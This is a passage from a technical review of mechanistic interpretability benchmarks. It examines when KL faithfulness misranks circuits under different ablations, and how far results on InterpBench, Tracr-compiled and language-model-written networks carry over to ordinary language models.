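F(S) = −(average KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's),

Q(S) = share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model.

F is the faithfulness score, measured on 100 validation prompts. Q measures behaviour on 100 other prompts, and always uses interchange interventions, which Geng and colleagues call resampling. (For the year task, Q instead counts answers that name a later year.) If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W the one with the lower Q, faithfulness misranks the pair when

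Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

### Making the listed edges run

When Geng and colleagues ran the planted circuits, they kept every edge that leaves a circuit node, not just the edges in the answer key. With only the key's edges, a planted circuit could fail a faithfulness test because of how the program runs it. For example, the answer key for the frac_prevs model, which was not among their ten, has no edge from the MLP to the output. An edge-based program would therefore fill that connection with a value from another input, although InterpBench's own node-based evaluation keeps the connection.

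The ten circuits grew from 9–30 listed edges to 72–587. The same rule would turn the four listed edges of frac_prevs into 43, counting each head's three inputs separately. Of these, 33 lead to components outside the circuit, whose outputs the evaluation replaces anyway, so these edges cannot affect the result. The larger circuits must contain many such edges too, which probably explains why replacing one of the 587 edges in case 113 left the average agreement practically unchanged, at 99.92% instead of 99.93%.

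### How often faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

In the InterpBench models, faithfulness misranked between 0.7% (case 2) and 16.3% (case 25) of rival pairs under resampling, 1.1% to 21.6% under mean replacement and 8.4% to 70.2% under zero replacement. In the language models, it misranked 4.4% to 7.8% under resampling, 6.2% to 24.7% under mean replacement and 18.6% to 53.4% under zero replacement.

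In many of these misrankings, the preferred circuit was only slightly worse on Q. The table pools all pairs and shows separately the misrankings in which the preferred circuit was at least 5 percentage points worse.

| Replacement | InterpBench, all misrankings | InterpBench, 5 points or more | Language models, all misrankings | Language models, 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 3.1% | 0.7% | 5.7% | 0.7% |
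| Mean | 6.0% | 2.2% | 15.5% | 5.9% |
| Zero | 33.2% | 23.2% | 32.1% | 21.0% |

The small misrankings may be partly noise. On IOI, Q is computed from 300 answers (100 prompts with three replacements each), so one answer changes it by 0.33 points. This is also the average loss when resampling misranked the published IOI circuit against a rival.

Some misrankings also arise when F and Q are both measured correctly, because they measure different things. Suppose the full model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "yes" and 0.4 to "no". One circuit assigns 0.49 and 0.51, and another assigns 0.9 and 0.1. The first circuit gives the wrong answer but has a KL divergence of only 0.02, while the second gives the right answer but has a divergence of 0.31. The first therefore ranks higher on faithfulness and the second ranks higher on Q.

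### Case 93

Neither explanation accounts for the results of zero replacement in case 93. The planted circuit there agrees with the full model on 99.89% of answers, and Q falls steeply as more of its edges are replaced. Yet the faithfulness score increasingly favoured the damaged circuits:

| Edges replaced | Average Q of the rivals | Rivals misranked against the planted circuit |
|---|---|---|
| one | 92.9% | 10 of 30 |
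| 5% | 85.7% | 17 of 30 |
| 10% | 65.5% | 18 of 30 |
| 20% | 46.5% | 25 of 30 |
| 50% | 15.2% | 29 of 30 |
| 75% | 10.8% | 30 of 30 |

Zero replacement ranked the worse circuit higher in 11,289 of 16,110 pairs of rivals (70.1%), with an average loss of 55 points. Resampling did so in 1.2% of the same pairs and mean replacement in 1.9%.

Much of the misranking comes from combining zero replacement with KL divergence. When Geng and colleagues scored the same runs by the difference in probability between right and wrong answers, only 7.9% of pairs were misranked. The figure was 6.1% when they used the difference in logits.

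A likely reason is that KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many correct answers. If the full model is practically certain of the right answer, the divergence is −ln p, where p is the probability the circuit assigns to that answer. A circuit that is right and certain on nine prompts out of ten, but gives the right answer a probability of e⁻⁵⁰ on the tenth, has an average divergence of 50/10 = 5. A useless circuit that always spreads its probability evenly over ten answers gets a better score, with a divergence of ln 10 ≈ 2.3.

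Zeros could easily cause a working circuit to make such confident mistakes, because they create activations that did not occur in its training. The sizes of the differences fit this explanation: in a quarter of the InterpBench misrankings that involved a planted circuit and zero replacement, the two divergences differed by at least 48.

However, changing the score does not always solve the problem. On IOI with zero replacement, KL divergence misranked 19.5% of rival pairs, while the logit difference misranked 78.7% and the probability difference 74.4%.

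### Circuits that search methods found

Random swaps produce many circuits that no sensible method would return, so Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison with circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edge SP. They ran each method 30 times per task and took a circuit the same size as the reference from each run.

Under resampling, KL faithfulness ranked the worse of two circuits from the same method above the better one in 2.5% to 16.2% of InterpBench pairs, depending on the method, and in 13.2% to 24.4% of language-model pairs. The two circuits in these misranked pairs were usually almost equally good. The higher-ranked circuit was at least 5 points worse in only 2 of the 1,310 InterpBench misrankings and 36 of the 959 in the language models. Under zero replacement, large gaps were more common in the language models, occurring in 506 of 2,192 misrankings.

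### Restoring signals from the intact model

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and replacing those signals changes the conditions under which the components work. A worse circuit may happen to perform better under the new conditions.

To test this, they picked 100 misranked pairs from the circuits the search methods found. Fifty came from the ten InterpBench models, 37 from GPT-2 small and 13 from the four-layer attention model. In each pair, faithfulness ranked one circuit higher on both the validation and the test prompts, even though that circuit was at least 0.5 points worse on Q.

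They recorded the signals that the intact model sends on each prompt, then restored some of them on connections outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. They chose the connections at random, in groups that feed the same component, and tried ten selections at each of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. They counted a repair only if the better circuit then ranked higher on faithfulness for both sets of prompts.

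This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, 49 from the language models and 47 from InterpBench. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups, typically the inputs to a single component.

The result shows that the replaced signals can determine which circuit ranks higher, but the 96% figure overstates how strongly it supports the explanation. Each pair had up to 50 attempts. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of reversing the ranking, at least one of 50 would succeed 99.5% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the real attempts were not independent and a repair had to hold on two sets of prompts. But Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls, and it would help to know how often the same procedure turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. If that happened just as often, restoration would be changing close rankings in either direction rather than correcting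 them.

Restored signals can also carry information that the circuit could not compute by itself, so Geng and colleagues present the procedure as a diagnostic rather than a better faithfulness score.

### Is the yardstick fair?

Q itself depends on an intervention, since a circuit counts as "worse" when it reproduces fewer of the model's answers under resampling. The high misranking rates for zero replacement therefore partly reflect disagreement between the two interventions. The comparison favors resampling because it is used to compute both Q and one of the scores tested against Q.

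In InterpBench it has a second advantage, because SIIT trained the models with very similar swaps but with nothing like zero ablation.

Geng and colleagues defend Q by noting that it is high for the planted circuits and generally falls as more of a circuit is replaced. This makes Q a reasonable measure of damage, but it cannot identify the true circuit. EAP-IG's circuits had a higher average Q than the planted circuit in nine of the ten InterpBench models, and the same Q in the tenth. The size rule may have helped them, because if a planted circuit includes useless edges, a found circuit of the same size can use helpful ones instead. Q is also less convincing on the Python task, where the published circuit agrees with the full model on only 34% of answers.

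Because the correct circuits are known, part of the argument does not depend on Q. Every planted circuit has a Q of at least 97.33%, so no other circuit can score 5 points higher. When a planted circuit and a damaged copy differ by 5 points or more, the damaged copy must therefore be the worse one. Faithfulness still scored the damaged copy higher in 364 of 1,769 comparisons under zero replacement, in one under mean replacement, and in none under resampling. Mean replacement did almost as well as resampling, although it was not used in training or in defining Q.

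This is good evidence against using KL faithfulness with zero replacement to choose between circuits in these models. The evidence against resampling is much weaker, because it consists mostly of small differences in Q.

### Interactions depend on the choice of coordinates

Known programs can also test measures of how components work together. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) studies how to design interventions that reveal the effects of a model's internal parts. Each design starts with a choice of coordinates, the quantities that the researcher changes and measures. With Tracr, the researcher can vary this choice while keeping the computation the same.

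Erramilli compiled three programs that read sequences of the letters A, B and C. One reports a property of the current letter. The other two detect an A followed by a B, but one stores the result as a number and the other as true or false. He examined their variables on all 243 possible inputs, once with every variable the compiler created and once with only those available before the model combines the two letters.

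A weighted sum of the full set of variables predicts the detector perfectly, because one of them encodes whether "AB" is present. The best weighted sum of the restricted set explains only about half of the variance.

A short calculation shows where the half comes from. Let p be 1 if the previous letter is A, and q be 1 if the current letter is B, with both 0 otherwise. The detector computes p × q. If all letters are equally likely and independent, the best weighted sum is p/3 + q/3 − 1/9:

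| p | q | Detector | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |

This sum explains exactly half of the detector's variance. Adding the product p × q as a third term made the prediction perfect in Erramilli's experiment.

The measured interaction therefore depends on the coordinates as well as the program. Starting from "AB", setting p, q or both to 0 lowers the detector from 1 to 0. The joint effect is −1, while the separate effects add up to −2, so p and q interact. Changing the finished detector variable directly produces a single effect and no interaction, which is also a correct description of the program.

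Erramilli also checked that the model's output uses the detector. Removing the detector's variables just before the output step lowered R², the share of the output's variance that the model accounts for, from 1.00 to −0.05 in the numerical program and −0.51 in the true-or-false one. A negative R² means the model does worse than always guessing the average. Erramilli attributes the −0.51 to zero ablation setting the directions for "true" and "false" to 0 at the same time, which never happens in normal use.

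Writing back a detector rebuilt from the weighted sum raised R² to only about 0.55 in both programs. A version that included the product restored R² to 1.00. These edits came just before the output step, so they do not show whether a rebuilt detector would also work if written into an earlier layer.

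## How far results on these models carry over to ordinary ones

A researcher who tests a method on TracrBench or InterpBench usually wants to know how well it will work on a language model. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared the InterpBench models with "natural" ones, small transformers trained on the same tasks using only inputs and outputs. These natural models are equally small and were not trained on natural language.

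The table gives two comparisons with the natural models. The first is the KL divergence between histograms of the weights for case 3 (frac_prevs), which is 0 when the histograms are identical. The second is the correlation between the models' accuracies as ACDC prunes them more heavily, averaged over five cases.

| Model | Divergence from natural weights | Correlation with natural accuracy after pruning |
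|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

### What a weight histogram shows

The compiled model's divergence is large because nearly all its weights are zero, so their histogram is a single spike. SIIT removes this defect, while linear compression of the residual stream only partly removes it.

But a histogram only counts how often each value occurs and ignores where the values are. The matrices

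(1 0 / 0 1) and (1 1 / 0 0)

both contain two ones and two zeros. The first returns its two inputs unchanged, while the second adds them together and loses the separate values.

An experiment on other small networks shows how much can depend on the arrangement of the weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave two language models the raw weights of four networks that play simple computer games. Both models named the right game every time over three runs. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, which leaves every histogram of the weights unchanged, both models fell to chance.

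Natural and SIIT models also start from random weights, so some of their similarity may come from initialization rather than training. A divergence of 0.16 is therefore good evidence that the weights aren't unnaturally sparse, but weak evidence that the model computes the way natural models do.

### What the pruning comparison shows

The second comparison is of behaviour. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on each model at a range of thresholds, mean-ablated the nodes it rejected, and recorded the accuracy at each threshold. They then measured how strongly the accuracies of two models correlated. In a separate sample of 11 cases, SIIT models consistently correlated more strongly with natural models than compiled ones did.

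A correlation can be perfect even if one model does much worse than the other. For example, accuracies of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 correlate perfectly with accuracies of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. Gupta and colleagues also compared average accuracy across thresholds on the 16 main tasks, which avoids this problem, and again found SIIT and natural models the most similar.

However, Gupta and colleagues trained new SIIT and natural models for this comparison instead of using the released InterpBench models. They gave the new models the same architecture as the compiled ones to keep the number of edges equal. The comparison therefore tests the training method without the extra heads that InterpBench adds to make circuits harder to find.

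Plain IIT came slightly closer to natural training on both measures. Gupta and colleagues suggest that its correlation is higher because it leaves nodes outside the circuit unconstrained, but they consider the differences too small to support strong claims. Natural training does not stop those nodes from affecting the output, so it would be unsurprising if SIIT made models somewhat less realistic. In the IIT models, some nodes outside the circuit had large effects on the output, so a model can resemble a naturally trained one on these measures even when its supposed ground-truth circuit is wrong.

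### If a method works on trained models, must it work on compiled ones?

Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on compiled ones, because compiled weights are simpler. The reverse doesn't hold, since a method might succeed on compiled transformers only because their weights are so sparse. They therefore recommend TracrBench for testing methods but not for developing them. A developer who kept adjusting a method until it worked on compiled weights might end up with one that works only on those weights.

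The first half of this argument is reasonable but has exceptions, because compiled weights are extreme as well as simple. Consider a compiled head that copies a token from one selected position. With Tracr's scaled match scores (100 for the selected position, 50 for the BOS token and 0 for the rest), the selected position's attention weight a is about 1 − e⁻⁵⁰. The slope of this weight with respect to the score is

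a(1 − a) ≈ e⁻⁵⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻²².

If a swap changes the key so that the score drops from 100 to 0, the attention weight falls from almost 1 to almost 0. EAP, which multiplies the slope by the size of the change, would predict a fall of only 2 × 10⁻²⁰. In a trained head with an attention weight of 0.9, the slope is 0.09, which is large enough that EAP can predict a noticeable change.

A gradient-based method could therefore miss this connection in a compiled model and find a similar one in a trained model. Methods that swap the values directly don't have this problem, so their failure on a compiled model is much better evidence of a fault in the method.

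### If a method fails on InterpBench, will it fail on large models?

Gupta and colleagues make a similar argument about their own suite. They call it a "worst-case analysis" and say that methods unable to find accurate circuits in the suite's small, simple models won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models.

This would follow if InterpBench models were easier in every way that matters to the method. They are much easier in some ways. For example, single swaps separate the circuit from the other nodes far more clearly in the planted IOI model than in GPT-2 small. But the way Gupta and colleagues built the models may create difficulties that ordinary models don't have.

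Very small gradients are one such difficulty. GPT-2 small's average logit gap on IOI is 3.56, which gives the loss a slope of about −0.03. At a gap of 10, the slope is about 600 times smaller. A small model trained until it makes no mistakes could plausibly reach such a gap, and a method that relies on the slope could then fail for a reason that doesn't apply to GPT-2 small. EAP-IG avoids this difficulty, and much of plain EAP's apparent failure in 2024 probably came from the scoring.

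A method's type of intervention can also put it at a disadvantage. SIIT trains the models with swaps much like those ACDC uses, which helps ACDC but not methods based on zero ablation. Those methods may also score lower for reporting contributions that are real but constant.

Normalisation probably has the opposite effect. Compiled models have no normalisation layers, and Gupta and colleagues don't mention any in their description of the trained models. The architecture file released with each model should show whether the layers are there. If they are missing, the models lack a complication found in GPT-2 and most other transformers.

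Normalisation makes each node's contribution depend on what the other nodes write. Suppose one node writes (3, 0) to the residual stream, another writes (0, 4), and the next layer divides the sum by its length, which is 5. The first node's contribution becomes 3/5 = 0.6. If the second node's output is set to zero, the length falls to 3 and the first node's contribution rises to 1, although its own output hasn't changed. Separate tests of the two nodes would mix their contributions with this change of scale. A method that copes with normalisation should also work without it, so a sound method is unlikely to fail on InterpBench because the models there lack normalisation. But a method that succeeds on InterpBench may not work on ordinary models that use it.

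Training on a single task makes circuits easier to find because the rest of the model isn't used for other tasks, but it also makes the models unsuitable for some methods. For example, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs because their models have too few features for the results to mean much. If an SAE found nothing useful in frac_prevs, that would be no reason to expect it to fail on a language model.

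### The planted IOI models

The IOI models allow a more direct test of transfer, because researchers can run the same methods on the same kind of sentence in ordinary language models. In InterpBench's original six-layer version, Gupta and colleagues aligned each step of the circuit with a whole layer of four heads, so they didn't control how the step is divided among those heads. If one head performs the whole step, a method that finds only that head may score lower for leaving out the other three.

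Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained another model of the same size for their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). They used their own IOI sentences in batches of different lengths, and searched for the best weights for the three SIIT losses. The final training run took 70 hours on one H100 GPU, compared with one to eight hours on an older GPU for most InterpBench models. A much larger planted model could therefore need a lot of compute to train, even with a simple circuit.

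They then ran the same methods on this model and on ordinary language models. They measured edge AUROC on the planted model. The correct circuits in the ordinary models aren't known, so there they used circuit-model distance (CMD), which compares behaviour instead of edges. The table shows some of the results for IOI.

| Method | Planted model, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD | Llama-3.1 8B, CMD |
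|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not tested |

One version of EAP-IG takes steps between two activations, and the other takes steps between two inputs. Exact edge patching swaps each edge separately and measures the effect that EAP only estimates. The information flow routes method uses no interventions and keeps an edge if the sending node's output is similar to the receiving node's input.

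Exact edge patching did worse than random scores on the planted model but was the best method on GPT-2 small, which seems to contradict Gupta and colleagues' argument. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because it ignores the joint effects of several edges. The second reason can't explain why it did so much worse than EAP, which also ignores joint effects. Using fewer examples adds noise, but noise alone should push the score towards 0.5, not down to 0.28. The result remains unexplained and may reflect a problem with this particular model or its scoring.

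Success on the planted model did not always carry over either. Information flow routes had the same AUROC there as one version of EAP-IG, but on Llama they did worse than random scores, while EAP-IG was almost perfect. Part of the difference may come from the measures, since a method can rank edges well and still produce circuits that perform poorly.

Rank correlations calculated from the published figures show how similarly all ten methods that Mueller and colleagues ran are ordered on the planted model, GPT-2 small and Qwen. A correlation of 1 means that two orders are the same, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation is about 0 between the planted model and GPT-2 small, 0.65 between the planted model and Qwen, and 0.47 between GPT-2 small and Qwen. The order on Qwen was therefore at least as close to the order on the planted model as to the order on GPT-2 small. With only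 ten methods these numbers are rough, but they suggest that results can fail to carry over between two ordinary models too.

EAP-IG gives the most reason to think that results carry over. It did well on InterpBench's algorithmic tasks, and its input version had the best average results across the tasks and language models in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. That benchmark did not include ACDC, so it can't show whether ACDC's lead on InterpBench carries over.

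### Several circuits in one MLP

Anders and Garriga-Alonso built their multi-circuit models as a better test for SAEs. The circuits share MLPs, so a single neuron might be used in several tasks.

One reason to expect such neurons is that the combined model is only as wide as the widest single-task model, so the circuits have to share its space. Another is that each input belongs to just one task, and networks tend to overlap features that rarely occur together. But if an MLP has more neurons than the circuits need, each circuit could use its own. Anders and Garriga-Alonso could have forced circuits to share neurons, but they wanted sharing to develop through ordinary gradient descent.

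They had planned to train SAEs on the finished models, but building and training the models took longer than expected and left no time for it. New types of SAE were also appearing quickly, so they concentrated on a framework others could use to test SAEs.

They also point out that if an SAE doesn't find the expected features in such a test, the SAE may not be at fault. SIIT doesn't control how an MLP represents its variables, so it may not have planted the features as intended.

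Distributed alignment search could distinguish between these explanations, since it uses the known high-level model to look for directions that carry a particular variable. If swapping activations along those directions had the effect the high-level model predicts, the variable would be present and the SAE would have failed to find it.

Mueller and colleagues made a similar comparison in ordinary language models. In Llama-3.1 8B, they looked for a variable that stores the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Averaged over layers, swaps had the expected effect 74% of the time with distributed alignment search, 69% with selected neurons and 55% with selected SAE features. But it is still a hypothesis that Llama uses this variable. In a planted model, researchers would at least know which variables the training was meant to produce.

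Even these models are simpler than a language model, because their task token specifies which single task to do. Ordinary text has no such label, and predicting its next word can require several circuits at once.

### Programs planted in a pretrained language model

Another approach starts with a real language model and adds a known algorithm. *Tracr-Injection* (Vergara-Browne and Soto, 2025) does this with GPT-2-large and three RASP programs. One counts the letter "x" in a text, another adds two whole numbers, and the third checks whether each type of bracket balances separately, so "[(])" counts as balanced.

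They compiled each program with Tracr and then fine-tuned GPT-2-large with three losses of equal weight:

loss = (error on the task) + (average over layers of 1 − cos(Whᵢ, cᵢ)) + (change in predictions on web text).

Here hᵢ is GPT-2-large's residual stream after layer i, cᵢ is the compiled model's, and W is a learned matrix that maps hᵢ into the smaller space of cᵢ. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the second loss trains GPT-2-large to contain the program's variables. The third loss keeps GPT-2-large close to the original model on ordinary text.

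GPT-2-large could still contain these variables without using them. To discourage this, Vergara-Browne and Soto kept the part of the residual stream that W reads and replaced the rest with values from another example in the batch. They did this after the last aligned layer, so the model had to get its answer mainly from the planted variables. This resembles SIIT's strictness loss, but applies to directions in the residual stream instead of whole nodes.

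The models learned all three tasks, and their performance on other text barely changed. On a collection of Shakespeare, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 569.7 for the original model and at most 572.4 after training on the tasks.

| Task | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Tracr-Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check brackets | 0.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Count "x" | 0.0% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
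| Add numbers | 0.1% | 99.7% | 95.0% |

The ordinary fine-tuning used only the first and third losses. It did slightly better on every task, as Vergara-Browne and Soto expected, because nothing restricted how the model solved them.

Unfamiliar inputs are a better test of whether a model runs the planted program:

| Test | Can the compiled program do it? | Ordinary fine-tuning | Tracr-Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
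| Brackets that almost balance | yes | 75.3% | 96.6% |
| A new type of bracket | no | 84.3% | 99.1% |
| Count "x" when every letter is "x" | yes | 33.3% | 21.9% |
| Count "x" after changing every "y" to "z" | yes | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Add numbers that carry through every digit | yes | 49.1% | 47.8% |

The bracket results are promising, but the counting results are strong evidence that the counting model isn't running its planted program. That program only checks whether each letter is "x", so changing "y" to "z" should make no difference, but accuracy fell from 99.2% to 4.6%. The bracket model may not be running its program exactly either, since it handled a type of bracket that the program doesn't cover.

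Vergara-Browne and Soto also added noise to the bracket model's residual stream. Noise in the directions that hold the program's answer did more damage than noise in random directions. This is some evidence that the model uses the planted answer, but it doesn't show that the model reaches that answer by the program's intermediate steps.

Vergara-Browne and Soto hope that the method will provide known circuits for testing interpretability methods. It doesn't yet specify a full circuit as InterpBench does, because the second loss sets which variables should be present after each layer but not which heads or MLPs should compute them. They also acknowledge that the models don't seem to use the same variables on inputs very different from the training data. A researcher could use the models to look for planted variables on inputs similar to the training data, but not to score a list of circuit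 edges.

### Networks written by language models

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) reported that language models can write the weights of small networks without training the networks or using a compiler. They had AI agents write transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks, including multiplication, sorting and finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The agents tested and revised their models over many rounds. All 26 runs with Claude Opus 5.5 produced a model that was right on all 2,000 new test examples.

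These networks could extend the suites to harder algorithms and to language. One of them classifies film reviews as positive or negative, using a neuron for each of 1,515 word patterns and an attention layer that detects earlier words like "not" and reverses the positive evidence after them. TracrBench and InterpBench contain nothing similar. Opus 5.5 could describe each of the 13 algorithmic models in at most 200 words, and from each description alone a fresh session rebuilt a model that got every test example right.

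However, these models would need more work before they could serve as test cases. The paper describes no ground-truth list of edges and no tests of circuit-finding methods, so someone would have to work out each circuit from the public code. Some of the architectures are unusual. The model for greatest common divisors, for example, repeats a block of three neurons 1,000 times, which would be awkward for tools designed for ordinary transformers. Many of the models are also tiny. The median size of the smallest accurate model for each algorithmic task is 166 parameters.

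The weights of such networks are as artificial as Tracr's. Goworek and colleagues examined one that plays Breakout, in which 815 of 20,486 weights are nonzero. Two language models each translated it into Python using its weights and the game's rules, without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Goworek and colleagues think written networks could make interpretability tests more varied, but say their relevance to normally trained networks still has to be established.

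Further training doesn't look like an easy way to make the weights more natural. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) studied networks that language models wrote to play 20 unpublished games. In those with a fixed architecture, the first step of a standard reinforcement learning method removed most of their success, and so did random noise of the same size.

SIIT could avoid this problem by using a written network as the high-level model, as Gupta and colleagues did with compiled ones. A new transformer would then learn the circuit, starting from random weights, while the written weights stayed unchanged. But Tan and colleagues had trouble planting simpler programs, which suggests that harder algorithms may be difficult to plant this way.
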